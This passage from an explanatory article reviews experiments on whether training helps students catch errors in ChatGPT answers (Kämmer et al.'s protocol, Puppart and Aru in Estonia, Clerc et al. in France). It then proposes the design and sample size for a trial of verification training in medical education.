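Each student diagnoses two emergency cases while chatting with the coach. One patient has a clot in the lung that could be mistaken for a heart attack, and the other has a tear in the aorta that could be mistaken for a stroke. The cases proved hard in a pilot with 11 students and interns who had no help, where 27% diagnosed the clot and nobody diagnosed the tear. The human coaches are two recent graduates, both introduced as "Toni", who answer partly from scripts.

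The training is a page of text that explains three causes of diagnostic error (limited knowledge, settling on a diagnosis too early, and overconfidence) and suggests questions to ask the coach. The text is no longer shown once the student clicks to the next page.

Comparing groups 3 and 4 would show whether this page improves diagnosis with ChatGPT. The page does not teach verification, so the comparison would provide little evidence about it. Everyone who uses ChatGPT also learns beforehand that it can hallucinate, so even the untrained group has been warned. The researchers planted no errors, so they can study resistance to wrong advice only where GPT-4 or Toni happens to make a mistake. They plan to do this by reading the chats.

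The sample is also small for testing whether the effect of training differs between ChatGPT and a human coach. Kämmer and colleagues chose a sample size of 158 students to detect a medium-sized effect of training or of the type of coach. They would need about four times as many to detect an equally large difference between the effects of training with the two coaches.

Data collection was due to end in June 2024, but a search in December 2026 turned up only the protocol and no results.

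### Two experiments in schools

The study closest to a trial of error detection took place in Estonian secondary schools. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned final-year students to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with screenshots of real hallucinations. The other was a short general introduction. The 36 students in the analysis then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use that answer. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

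| | Control text | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in wrong answers accepted was not significant. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so 36 students were too few to show whether the true effect was a fall or a rise. The rise in right answers rejected was significant (P = 0.025).

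The AI literacy text seems to have made students more suspicious without making them more discerning. Students who read it made the right decision about 57% of the time, compared with 62% in the control group. Their d′, the measure Zhou and colleagues used for GP trainees, was also lower, at about 0.37 compared with 0.73 when calculated from the group averages. The gap could well be due to chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. If anything, the analysis should have favoured the training, because Puppart and Aru excluded five students for rushing through the AI literacy text and none for rushing through the control text.

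The students who read the AI literacy text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, so a survey asking only how informed they felt would have made the lesson look successful.

Reading a text for four minutes is a very light form of training, but other light interventions have done better. Puppart and Aru cite Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which reminders to verify an LLM's answers reduced both the acceptance of wrong advice and the rejection of right advice. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text had the same two effects with another kind of AI system. The reason the results differ is unclear, and chance is a real possibility with samples as small as the Estonian one.

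Practice may matter more than information. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information and so tended to produce a poor answer.

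Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these vague prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. When workshop pupils accepted one, they were about twice as likely as the others to ask a follow-up question (59.2% against 27.9%). They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

This is encouraging, but timetables decided which classes attended, so the 76 workshop pupils may have differed from the other 40 to begin with. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. More importantly for medicine, the poor answers came from vague questions, and a pupil could often see that such an answer was too general. Spotting one wrong dose in a fluent, specific answer is a different problem, and Clerc and colleagues state that neither the workshop nor the test included checking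 facts against outside sources.

### The trial that is missing

The same search found no trial that randomly assigned medical or other health professions students to training in verification and then counted the errors they caught. There may be one that the reviews and teaching guides do not cite. Some of the teaching material already exists. In the pilot *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's abilities and limits before a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot.

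A decisive trial would first need a fair comparison. One group could spend two hours learning to check AI output claim by claim, with feedback from a teacher. The other could get the usual advice to double-check AI output and spend the rest of the two hours studying the medicine that the test will cover, such as cardiology. This sets a high standard for the verification training, because knowing the subject is probably the best protection against false answers. If the first group doesn't do better, schools should spend the time teaching more medicine instead.

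In the test, each student could judge 40 chatbot answers, ten of which contain an error that a model actually made. Experts would use current sources to decide beforehand which answers are wrong. Students would not know how many errors there were. Unlike the trainees in Zhou's study, they should be allowed to look things up, within a time limit, because the training teaches them to do this. Logging what they open would show whether they checked more claims or chose better ones to check.

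The trial should report at least these results for each group:

- the share of wrong answers that students rejected
- the share of right answers that they rejected
- the time they took
- how they did some weeks later, on new answers and on a test without a chatbot.

Students who doubt a correct answer may look it up and then accept it, which takes a few minutes and perhaps teaches them something, or they may discard it and lose the information. The test should therefore record both their first impression and their judgement after checking.

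The second result also determines how many students the trial needs. Suppose that training raises the share of wrong answers caught from 40% to 50%. With ten wrong answers per student, and a modest tendency for some students to do consistently better than others, about 73 students per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If training also lowers the share of right answers accepted from 86% to 81%, detecting that drop would take about 112 students per group, even with 30 right answers each. A smaller trial could easily detect the improvement in catching errors but miss the loss of trust in right answers.

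A quarter of the answers in this test would be wrong, which is more than most students meet, and all the students would know they were looking for errors. An ordinary assignment some weeks later would better measure whether they check answers out of habit. It would include a chatbot's answer as one of the sources and not mention checking it. Teachers would have to explain the errors as soon as the students handed in their work.

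None of this would be especially expensive. The genetics exercise at the University of Virginia already has 155 students, fixed ChatGPT answers and staff who give feedback. If the teachers added an answer key and randomly assigned half the class to take the exercise before the test and the other half after it, they would have a trial in which every student still got the training. It would be large enough to detect the ten-point rise in errors caught, but not the five-point fall in trust.
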